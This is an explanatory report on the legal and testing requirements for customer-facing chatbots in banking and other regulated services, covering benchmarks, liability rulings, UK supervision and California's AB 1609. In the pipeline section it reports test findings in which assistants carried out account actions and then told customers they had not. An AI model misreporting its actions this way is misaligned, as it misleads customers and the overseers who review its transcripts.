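# Responsible AI requirements for customer-facing chatbots and virtual assistants in regulated services

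## How a customer-facing assistant works and what the firm behind it owes

A customer-facing assistant is a chatbot or voice system that a firm uses to serve its customers. Banks, insurers, health providers, energy suppliers and telecoms companies use assistants to answer questions about bills, cover and accounts, and increasingly to carry out requests such as blocking a card or moving an appointment. Older assistants follow rules that match a menu choice or keyword to a reply staff wrote in advance. Newer ones usually contain a language model, a program that is trained on a very large amount of text and composes replies word by word.

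Banks adopted the older kind early. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimates that over 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Language models reached customers later. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, describes a June 2024 workshop at which only three of 20 respondents said their organisation already used such models to deal with customers and the public. Fourteen of the 20 expected to start within two years, though respondents saw more potential for harm in this use than in any other. The sample is tiny, but at least one very large bank has since started a full rollout. According to *Itaú Extends Generative AI to All Customers by End of 2026* (Blake, 2026), the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco began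 with about 300,000 customers in July 2026 and planned to reach all its customers by the end of the year.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a customer of a US bank types "¿Me pueden devolver el cargo por sobregiro?" (Can you refund my overdraft fee?) into a chat window. A bank charges an overdraft fee when it pays a transaction that the account could not cover. Say the fee was $35, for a debit card purchase at a supermarket.

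The right answer depends on whether the customer opted in to overdraft fees, which she has not mentioned. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to obtain the customer's affirmative consent before charging a fee for covering a cash machine withdrawal or a one-time debit card payment. The CFPB's official interpretation adds that a bank may pay such an overdraft without consent, but may not then charge for it. So if this customer never opted in, the bank had no right to the $35. If she did, a refund depends on the bank's goodwill policy. An assistant that treats every such message as a request for goodwill will give the wrong answer to customers who never opted in.

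**Language detection.** Software labels the message as Spanish. Some systems then translate it into English and translate the answer back, while others send the Spanish directly to the model. A seven-word message gives the software little evidence to identify the language, and many customers mix languages. Vocabulary also varies by region. The usual word for an overdraft is *sobregiro* in much of Latin America and *descubierto* in Spain. The CFPB warned that technology trained on a few dialects makes it hard for people with limited English to get help. If the question is misread at this stage, every later component works from the error.

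**Identity check.** The assistant can explain the fee policy to anyone, but it must know who is asking before it discusses a particular customer's fee. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested identity checks in a simulated retail bank whose manual paraphrases EU law and requires a date of birth and the last card digits before any account information or action. The test ran four moderately sized language models through 3,120 conversations, and they handled every identity-check case correctly. When a spouse or representative asked, they were correct in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the software around the model.

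Customers also create a risk by volunteering more information than the bank needs. Belen Sağlam (2020), in *Is your chatbot GDPR compliant?*, gives the example of someone who types an account number and PIN to get a balance. According to Blake, Itaú addresses this risk with a layer that removes sensitive data from messages before they reach the outside models.

**Retrieval.** The system now looks up passages in the bank's own documents for the model to use in its answer, because the model's training data may not contain the current fee schedule and may well contain an old one. Finding the right passages is difficult. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated bank with 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them. For the overdraft question, the search might return last year's fees, the refund limit for business accounts, or nothing useful.

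Huyut measured how often the models broke a rule when they could reach the manual only by searching it. They did so in 17.1% of the conversations where the search found no relevant section and in 10.3% of those where it found one. Only 111 conversations fall in the first group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

**The draft.** The model writes a reply from the question, the passages and the account data. It may hallucinate, which means producing a false statement in the same fluent tone as a true one. It may also have the right documents but apply them badly. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks when it had to search. The best score was only 39.7% when the researchers supplied exactly the documents needed, so better search would have prevented only some of the failures.

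Scores have risen since. The *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a best result of 51.3%, by the model Qwen3.8 Max. Some of the newest models may have no score, because Artificial Analysis has replaced the test in its main index with a broader one. A firm can avoid the drafting problem with approved answers, which its staff write and sign off and the assistant only selects. However, a fixed text cannot address an unforeseen situation.

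A **guardrail** is a separate check that blocks, rewrites or reroutes a message before the model or the customer sees it. It can be a list of forbidden phrases, code that compares a refund with a limit, or a second model that reads the draft. Huyut had a second copy of the assistant's model review every message and account action. The share of conversations with violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the assistant refused no more legitimate requests than before.

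On one rule, a 14-day window for withdrawing from a credit agreement, the models got 66.7% of cases right with or without the reviewer. Huyut suggests this is probably because the reviewer miscounts the days just as the models do. A goodwill policy of one refund in any twelve months would require the same kind of counting, which ordinary code does better than a second model.

**The account system.** The model must call the bank's systems to check whether the customer opted in and to return the fee. It does this through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets it use. The look-up often comes before the draft, and an assistant may repeat these steps several times. Huyut's simulated bank allowed refunds of up to €50 per conversation, or €200 for a business, and required escalation above that. The models handled 87% to 96% of fee cases correctly, again depending on the software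 around them. *CXBench*, a set of customer-service tests by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter arrangement in which the model only prepares the action and the surrounding software submits it after the customer has confirmed the details.

In the oddest failure at this point, the assistant takes an action and then tells the customer that it did not. Huyut found this in 26% of the conversations with a violation. Typically the assistant processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline, then wrote that the deadline had passed and it could do nothing. Huyut treats the figure as approximate because the scripted customer's follow-up message was written as if the assistant had refused, which may have prompted the denial. In the overdraft case, the customer would read that the fee stands while $35 arrives in her account, and a manager checking the transcript would see a correct refusal.

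**Answer or handoff.** The assistant sends its reply or transfers the conversation to a human agent. A handoff makes sense here if the refund exceeds the assistant's limit, or if the customer says she never agreed to overdraft coverage, which turns a request for a favour into a dispute. The CFPB noted that a chatbot may miss a dispute if it recognises only specific words, and complaints in the agency's files describe "doom loops" in which the chatbot repeats the same replies and the customer cannot reach a person. The transfer can also fail if the queue is long, the agent speaks no Spanish, or the agent receives no record of the chat and has to start over.

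### What changes when the service is regulated

Any business can get into trouble for what its chatbot tells people. A regulated service, one whose provider operates under supervision by sector law, carries further duties, and automation does not remove them. The CFPB put it this way for US finance: chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer laws as the processes they replace. (Its report imposed no obligations of its own.)

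Some of these duties concern what the assistant tells the customer. Yu and colleagues give a banking example from Regulation E. When a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must say so at that moment and give the address. An assistant that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice has not done its job. The researchers wrote 120 tasks across banking, telecoms, insurance, health care, utilities and government benefits, and graded the result and the process separately. Seven models reached the right result in 69% of runs, but did so by a compliant process in only 14% of runs. In banking the figures were 94% and 6%. The grades reflect the rules as the benchmark encodes them, some of which are institutional controls and not law, and none of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026. Even so, a firm that checks only whether the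 dispute was filed would miss most of the failures.

Recommending a particular fund to a particular customer legally counts as advice, whereas explaining what an overdraft costs is information. Under the EU's investment directive, MiFID II, a firm must check whether a complex product is appropriate for the customer and warn if it is not. In health care, a patient might ask a clinic's assistant to move an appointment and mention a new pain in the chest. The assistant then holds health data, which EU data protection law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data, and a reassuring reply could amount to clinical advice from a system meant only for scheduling.

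Firms handle complaints through formal procedures, but customers rarely say that they are making one. For example, an energy customer might write that her bill is wrong, that she has said so twice, and that her son's breathing equipment runs on mains power. Her message is a complaint even though it doesn't use the word. It also shows that her household is vulnerable, meaning that health, circumstances or abilities make harm from poor service more likely. Suppliers in Great Britain must keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra help, so her message should start both the complaints procedure and the procedure for the register, in addition to any answer about the bill.

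Finally, the firm has to be able to show afterwards what happened. For overdraft fees, it needs a record of the customer's consent, because the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024) argued that charging a fee without adequate evidence of an opt-in could help prove a violation. A transcript alone is a poor record of an assistant's conduct because the log of executed actions may contradict it, as Huyut's denials show. Keeping everything also has a drawback, because chat logs fill up with account details. The CFPB wanted firms to treat these logs as sensitive consumer information.

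### Four requirements that a firm can check

"Responsible AI" is too vague to test. Four narrower requirements are not.

*Accuracy* means that every statement in the answer agrees with the law, the firm's current terms and the customer's records. The answer must also include everything the firm is required to say, and any claim about an action must match the action log. A tester can set up an account with no opt-in, ask about the fee, and check whether the answer says that the bank should not have charged it.

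*Language fidelity* means answering in the customer's language with the same meaning as the firm's correct answer in its main working language. The check is to ask the overdraft question in Spanish and in English on identical accounts and compare the amounts, conditions, deadlines and next steps. A Spanish answer that omits a condition fails, even if it is fluent.

*Escalation* means handing the conversation to a human agent who has the record and the power to act. It happens when the customer asks for a person or when a preset condition applies, such as a dispute or a refund above the limit. Testers can include these conditions in trial conversations and count how many of those conversations reach such an agent.

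*Transparency* depends on telling customers that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do. A firm can check whether its notice appears before the customer relies on an answer, whether it also appears in Spanish, and whether it is true. For example, a notice that promises a human agent at any time is false if agents work only until six.

All four have roots in general principles. Transparency comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), which asks organisations to make people aware that they are interacting with AI, explain its capabilities and limitations, and enable those it harms to challenge its output. It also asks for human agency and oversight. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, treats validity and reliability as the basis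 of trustworthiness and calls for accuracy to be measured on realistic test sets. It adds that human intervention may be necessary where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, which supports escalation. Language fidelity can be inferred from NIST's suggestion to break accuracy results down by segment. If the segments are languages, a gap between them is a defect that an overall average would hide. Neither document sets a pass mark. NIST leaves thresholds to human judgment, and its framework is under revision.

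### Containment and resolution

Firms commonly judge an assistant by its *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the customer got any help. The *resolution rate* is the share of conversations in which the customer's problem was solved.

Critics object to using containment (the share of conversations that never reach a human agent) as a target because it can rise while resolution (the share of conversations in which the problem is solved) falls. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, the assistant handles 800 without a handoff and solves the problem in 550 of them, while agents take the other 200 and solve 160. Containment is 80% and resolution is 71%. If the firm then makes the handoff button harder to find, and 100 customers who would have reached an agent give up, containment rises to 90%. Resolution falls to 63%, assuming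 agents would have helped those customers at the same rate as before.

Containment is also far easier to measure than resolution. The chat system records whether an agent joined, but when a customer stops replying, the firm needs other evidence, such as a repeat call or the state of the account, to tell whether the customer was satisfied or gave up. A high resolution rate does not prove compliance either, as the gap between 69% and 14% in the tests by Yu and colleagues shows.

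### Where opinions divide

Some argue that general duties, such as treating customers fairly and not misleading them, already bind a firm that uses an assistant, so no special rules for AI are needed. Others argue that customers need a legal right to reach a person, because a firm that saves money whenever the assistant handles a conversation without staff has a reason to make staff hard to reach. Views also differ on how freely an assistant may answer and act. The cautious position is to confine it to approved answers and simple look-ups, while the permissive position is to let it compose replies and change accounts within limits that guardrails and the account system enforce.

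## The view that general duties are enough

The case for relying on general duties is that a firm is responsible for what it tells its customers, whatever it uses to tell them. If a branch employee tells the overdraft customer that her $35 fee stands, although she never opted in, the bank has misinformed her. The same is true if the statement comes from a leaflet, a web page or a virtual assistant. On this view, a law about chatbots would give her no extra protection, because the bank already owed her a correct answer.

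*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) relays a version of the argument by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who hold that an AI agent acts for the organisation that deploys it. A company would be liable for the errors of people it hired to write summaries, so it should be liable for the errors of software that does the same job. Otherwise firms would gain most by automating the conversations in which mistakes are most expensive.

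The argument is also practical, because a rule for chatbots needs a definition of a chatbot, and firms use menu systems, language models, voice lines and human agents who read out model-written drafts. A duty to give correct information covers all of them and still applies when the technology changes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, reasons similarly. It wants firms to have flexibility to adapt, prefers existing frameworks to detailed rules, and plans no extra regulations for AI.

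General duties may also have made firms cautious. Bagattini and colleagues suggest that compliance and reputational risks may have held back customer-facing uses of language models in 2024, though their workshop did not test this explanation. Few rules specific to chatbots were in force at the time, so any compliance risk probably came from general law.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known test of this view is a small claim over two plane tickets. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Two words in the reply linked to a page on the same website stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

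Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the parties could not agree on a refund. Moffatt then took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia without a lawyer.

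In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

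That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong. Air Canada owed him a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. The statement was inaccurate, as the airline's own web page showed. Moffatt's reliance on it was reasonable, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. The reliance caused a loss because he would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare.

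Rivers gave the least attention to the remaining element, negligence. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had pointed to the correct web page, but Rivers said it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. He did not say how much testing would have been enough, and would have had difficulty doing so, because Air Canada supplied no information about what kind of chatbot it was. An airline that presented test results and a record of corrections would have had a much better argument.

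For the damages, Rivers accepted Moffatt's evidence that an agent had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way, since Air Canada offered no other figure. With taxes and charges he put the correct price of both flights at $979.48 and the price paid at $1,630.36, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (The line items in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two slips in the addition cost Moffatt $20.)

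Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed automated tools. This fits the argument of those who defend general duties, that existing law can cover new technology. However, according to Deneys' *Company is liable for chatbot miscommunications, holds Canadian tribunal*, the tribunal's decisions may persuade later courts but do not bind them.

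### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, also held a firm responsible in May 2026, under a different kind of law. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, ran a chatbot that answered patients' questions and offered appointments. When someone asked whether the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly said yes. In reply to further questions, it attributed to them two specialist titles that do not exist.

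The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. It could sue without an injured patient because German law allows qualified associations to seek injunctions against misleading commercial conduct.

A bank could easily end up making the same defence as Aesthetify. The company's website had never described the two managers as specialists, and the company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web texts and FAQs. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers involved no human decision and were not the company's conduct.

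The court held that Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The evidence of control was that the company stopped the false answers after the association complained, by adding an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The court also drew on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, attributed the output of contract-drafting software to the business behind it.

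The judges then found that the company would lose even if it were liable only for carelessness. Patients obviously want to know a doctor's qualifications, a careful operator should have foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate them, and the company could have fixed the problem before launch. The court left open whether a firm is also liable for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

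The injunction carries a penalty of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, a stronger incentive than $812. It may be overturned, though. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the case as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice permitted.

A Munich court took a similar view of search engines. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, it treated AI-generated overviews as the search operator's own content, so the operator could not use the legal protections for companies that host or index other people's material. The case concerned businesses that the overviews had defamed, not customers, but the court rejected a defence that a bank might try. According to Heaton, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

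American courts had produced no comparable ruling by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). One existing doctrine, *apparent authority*, could lead to the same result. It can bind a firm when the firm's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that someone speaks for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a branded chat window in an official customer-service role creates such a belief. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though DLA Piper points out that they may still contest causation and foreseeability. The law is specific to AI, but its purpose is to stop defendants from using AI as an excuse under general law.

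The main ruling on the other side comes from China. A user asked a language-model app about university admissions, and it described a campus that does not exist. When the user objected, the app promised to pay 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) dates the judgment to 29 December 2025. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that the AI could not make a legally binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that Chinese courts now consider whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone does not create liability. Clear warnings and technical safeguards such as retrieval count in the provider's favour.

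These outcomes conflict less than they seem to. Air Canada and Aesthetify used their chatbots to describe their own fares and doctors, and they could check that information more easily than anyone else. The Chinese developer ran a general-purpose app and had no special knowledge of that university. A bank's chatbot that misstates the bank's refund policy is much closer to the Canadian and German cases.

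The promise of money is harder to dismiss, since a bank's assistant may also promise money. Moffatt did not settle whether such a promise binds the firm as a contract. Rivers awarded damages for a careless statement, and he meant the sum to match the discount only because of how he measured the loss. If an assistant offered the overdraft customer a $500 goodwill payment and she never relied on it, the case would raise the question of contract directly.

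The rulings also apply different standards of responsibility. Aesthetify had to stop the misleading statements whether or not it had been careless, while Moffatt had to prove a lack of reasonable care. Under negligence law, then, a firm does not always answer for its assistant's errors. In Huyut's tests, for example, review by a second model left most violations in place. If a court accepted such a review as reasonable care, customers harmed by the violations it missed could be left with their losses.

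### Whether a disclaimer can shift the loss

A firm might respond to these rulings by adding a disclaimer to the chat window that answers may be wrong. The firm could try to use it as a contract term to exclude liability, or it could serve as a warning that makes it unreasonable for the customer to rely on the answer.

Swiss law gives a bank little room to exclude liability. Jotterand (2024), in *Deploying banking chatbots*, considers a case like Moffatt's against a Swiss bank whose general terms contain an exclusion. Article 100 of the Code of Obligations restricts such clauses, and its second paragraph adds a limit for licensed industries that in principle covers banks. A judge could therefore strike out a clause that excludes liability for even slight negligence by the bank. The rules on unfair competition, particularly those on unusual clauses, may also bar the exclusion.

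Article 101 may offer a way around this, because it lets a bank exclude liability for the minor negligence of its *auxiliaries*, the people or companies it uses to perform its obligations. If the firm that supplies the language model counts as an auxiliary, the bank might exclude liability for that firm's minor negligence while remaining liable for its own. But an assistant can involve a model supplier, a database supplier, a developer, an integrator and an operator, and Jotterand concludes that only a concrete analysis of each one's role can settle whether it is an auxiliary. The customer would have to find out which company's mistake produced the answer.

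Air Canada also raised a contract defence based on terms in its tariff. It did not submit the text of those terms, so the tribunal never decided whether a suitable clause would have worked.

Courts have given warnings different weight. The court in Hangzhou counted them in the provider's favor. In Hamm, Aesthetify argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and checks what they say. The court found no basis for this and thought that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that a company would probably not have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

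The German reasoning is more convincing for regulated services. A warning to check an answer is useful only if the customer has a better source to check it against. For a question about her own account, the bank is the only source, and it may have sent her to the assistant.

### The Consumer Duty and the supervisors

The view has become official policy in the United Kingdom, mainly through the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that took effect in July 2023. The Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules, none of which mentions chatbots, cover products, price, customer understanding and customer support.

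The rules still apply to an assistant in several ways. The rules on understanding require a firm to communicate in a way its customers are likely to understand and to give them the information they need to make timely decisions. An assistant falls short if it quotes an overdraft clause correctly but the customer cannot understand it. The rules on support forbid unreasonable barriers, so an assistant that answers questions about new loans instantly but keeps redirecting people who want to complain is a problem even if everything it writes is true. Firms must also consider vulnerable customers and monitor outcomes for different groups, which a containment rate does not measure.

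The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned to look at AI in retail finance over the longer term, applied the Duty directly to automated service. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, firms cannot assume that an AI-first, one-size-fits-all approach will satisfy the Duty. The review found that 45% of consumers, who were generally older and on lower incomes, saw no benefit in financial AI. A bank that replaces its phone lines with an assistant may therefore serve these customers worse, even if it improves service for its average customer.

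The FCA did not change its approach after the review. In January, Mills had said in *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services* (2026) that the regulator remained "outcomes-based and technology-neutral". The review came out in July, after MPs criticised the regulators (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). In October the FCA decided to incorporate the review's six recommendations into existing work and to test how firms use AI (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026).

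On 19 October the FCA also published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its testing programmes for firms. It updated the collection on 1 December. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says the collection is meant to help firms apply the existing framework to AI. In November the FCA issued a further statement on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as give answers. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, reports that the FCA warned in this statement that firms must communicate transparently.

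This guidance weakens the claim that general duties are enough on their own, because firms evidently needed the regulator to explain what the Duty means for AI. Defenders of the claim can reply that examples are easier to revise than a statute, as the December update shows.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, has firmly defended existing rules but has also described a different limit. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* quotes her as saying that the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable give the FCA "enough regulatory bite". Rusu (2026) gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series on 19 October. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports her concern that the boundary between regulated and unregulated financial advice from AI tools is becoming blurred.

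The Consumer Duty covers a bank's assistant because it binds the bank, but it does not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose provider is outside the FCA's remit, even if a customer asks both the same question. Surveys suggest that some people mistake such chatbots for regulated services. The FCA has responded by asking AI providers, in a speech, to do more to protect consumers, as Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate legislative change, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

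Other financial supervisors have taken similar positions. When Jotterand wrote in 2024, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had issued no specific opinion on chatbots. It expected AI systems to comply with the same laws as the processes they replace. It also named four areas of attention, including reliability and transparency, but did not say what firms should do about them. New Zealand's bank supervisors stepped up their scrutiny of AI in 2026, as reported in the Otago Daily Times article *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny*.

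In the United States, the CFPB's 2023 report likewise relied on existing law. Jotterand quotes its conclusion that chatbots built on language models were "an unreliable source for responding to customers", a judgement on the models of 2023. Since the report created no duties, US customers depend on how actively the agency enforces the laws it describes.

### Errors that never reach a court

Most mistakes by an assistant are too small to sue over. Suppose a bank's assistant wrongly tells 10,000 customers that a $35 fee stands. The bank keeps $350,000. If one customer in a thousand brings a claim and recovers the fee plus $125 in costs, the bank pays out $1,600. Liability on that scale gives the bank almost no reason to fix the assistant.

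A worse problem is that many customers will never know they were misinformed. Moffatt found out because the airline refused what its chatbot had promised. A bank customer whom an assistant wrongly denies a refund sees no such contradiction and simply bears the charge. Court cases about chatbots are therefore likely to over-represent false promises, and false refusals may be just as common.

Supporters of general duties reply that supervisors and ombudsmen do not depend on lawsuits. For supervisors, this is a good reply. The FCA can examine a firm's records or test its assistant without waiting for a victim, and it can require compensation for all 10,000 customers at once. The Hamm case, in which three plain questions to a chatbot were enough, shows that a consumer association with the right to sue can also do part of this work.

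This reply is weaker where customers can go to an ombudsman. UK customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS), which makes small claims worth pursuing. The customer must still suspect that something went wrong, though. Complaint data has the same limit. Customers complained to the CFPB about doom loops because they noticed them, but wrong answers that sounded right will be missing from the data. Complaints also don't show how often chatbots make errors.

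The FOS has asked for more than general principles. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*, the service told the FCA's review that rigid or opaque systems may overlook complex vulnerabilities, and that people who take financial "advice" from AI outside the service's remit have fewer routes to redress. It wanted the FCA to set clear expectations on how firms explain AI's part in a decision, what records they keep, when they escalate, and how they handle disputes in which no human took part, such as one between a customer's AI agent and a firm's chatbot.

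The request for records addresses the weakest point of this view. General law can make a bank responsible for a false answer, but someone must be able to show what the answer was. Moffatt had a screenshot, but most customers will not, so an ombudsman will depend on whatever the firm has kept. A supervisor can use a general duty to require firms to keep these records, but it must say so before the conversations take place. General duties also do not specify how easily a customer must be able to reach a person, which is the subject of California's AB 1609 and of the industry's objections to it.

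## The view that customers need a legal right to a person

The case for a specific right to a person starts from the firm's incentive to keep customers away from its staff. Under a general duty, someone has to show afterwards that the service was bad, whereas a customer with a right to a person only has to ask for one, even if she doesn't know whether the assistant's answer was wrong. Anyone can then check whether the firm connected her.

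A legal right to speak to a person mainly helps customers who already know they are stuck, because a customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to ask for one.

In California, labour unions pushed hardest for a legal right to a person. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, in January 2026 (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The Communications Workers of America District 9 sponsored the bill, which means it promoted the bill alongside Zbur. Nine labour organisations and the advocacy group TechEquity Action supported it, and 22 business groups opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a June hearing, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026).

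In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the union argues that assistants leave customers in repetitive loops and threaten to displace the workers who used to help them. If assistants solved every problem, customers would have little need for the law, but the union would still have a reason to want it, to protect those workers' jobs.

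Surveys strongly suggest that people dislike the chatbots they have used. In Ipsos research cited by the Assembly committee, 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively, and 88% preferred to talk to a human. Resolution rates also vary with the type of problem. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of chatbot users by the research firm Gartner, in which 58% of returns and cancellations were resolved but only 17% of billing disputes were. Billing disputes are common in banking, energy and telecoms.

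These surveys are two or three years old, and the chatbots in them were worse than the best current ones. But the rate of compliant runs was low in the 2026 tests by Yu and colleagues. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was certainly too generous when he told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI customer support "does not make mistakes".

### What AB 1609 requires

California enacted AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to a "large private business", one with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects people whose account address is in California.

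During its regular business hours, such a business must let customers ask for a human agent on every channel where it offers customer service. Once a customer asks, the business must make a good faith effort to do one of the following:

- connect her to an agent within 15 minutes, or
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which an agent will contact her.

After a customer reaches an agent, the business must also try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to one hour. The 15-minute limit for a response does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

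Suppose the overdraft customer lives in Fresno and asks for a person at 2:00 p.m. on a Tuesday. Under this law, her bank can connect her by 2:15 or arrange to call her by the same time on Wednesday. If she asks at 9:00 p.m., after the bank's customer service has closed, the bank owes her nothing until customer service reopens.

The time limit matters less than the "good faith effort" standard. A business meets that standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. A 50-minute wait is therefore not necessarily a violation, because the bank can reply that it planned its staffing to meet the limit and that demand was unusual that day. The law separately excuses failures caused by emergencies, IT outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the bank's reasonable control.

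Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law. The customer cannot sue under it, so her right depends on an official's decision to act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define how to count violations. A bank that left 1,000 customers waiting in a badly staffed month could owe almost $10 million if each customer counts as a violation, but at most $5,000, about five minutes' revenue for a business at the revenue threshold, if the whole month counts as one.

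AB 1609 also sets few requirements for the agent, whom it defines as any natural person who provides customer service or support for the business. It does not require the agent to have the record of the chat or the power to return the $35. Brinsa makes the same point about access to humans in general, writing that if the representative cannot reverse the charge, "the company simply staffed the dead end." The law also has no rule on which language the agent must speak.

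### Which regulated services it covers

The law covers banks and insurers above the revenue threshold. It also covers electricity and gas companies, although they are exempt during grid emergencies and safety shutoffs. Publicly owned utilities are not covered because the law applies only to private businesses.

Telecoms and water companies are exempt from AB 1609 only for services they provide under named orders of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, and only while they comply with those orders and any corrective action plan. A telecoms company that breaks its sector's service rules could therefore become subject to AB 1609 as well.

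Hospitals are exempt for almost everything a patient might contact them about, including appointments, referrals, billing and insurance. Health insurers and clinics without a hospital licence are not exempt. Pharmacies are also covered, but under a separate rule they may return a phone call within one business hour. This would help someone like the anonymous New Yorker whom Brinsa quotes, who wanted only to leave a voicemail but spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system to do it.

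Credit bureaus are exempt too, although errors in credit records can be difficult to correct without a person.

The law covers paid services. It also excludes services that "offer a free option" with a chance to pay for an upgrade, which could matter to banks. A bank with a free current account and a paid premium account might argue that the free one is excluded. The overdraft customer would have a good answer, because the bank charged her a fee and the law's definition of a service includes those for which a customer pays a fee. A customer who has never paid the bank anything would have a weaker case.

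### From five minutes to fifteen

The version of the bill dated 19 March 2026 was much stricter. It required businesses to connect customers to a person within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten minutes. Human service had to be available from 8 am to 6 pm every day, and online companies had to offer a telephone line.

CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter of 9 April from the state chamber of commerce and ten other trade associations, called the time limits "nonstarters". In its best example, a caller says she is the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The company must confirm the death, her identity and her legal authority, and the documents may be incomplete. An agent who hurries through these checks may hand the pension to a fraudster.

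The example is a stronger objection to the ten-minute cap than to the final law. Both versions limited only how long the customer waits, not how long the conversation lasts. However, an agent who checks documents often has to put the caller on hold, and ten minutes of waiting in total is very little for an estate. An hour is more realistic. CalChamber also worried that managers would press agents to finish one call so they could reach the next in time. A longer limit reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

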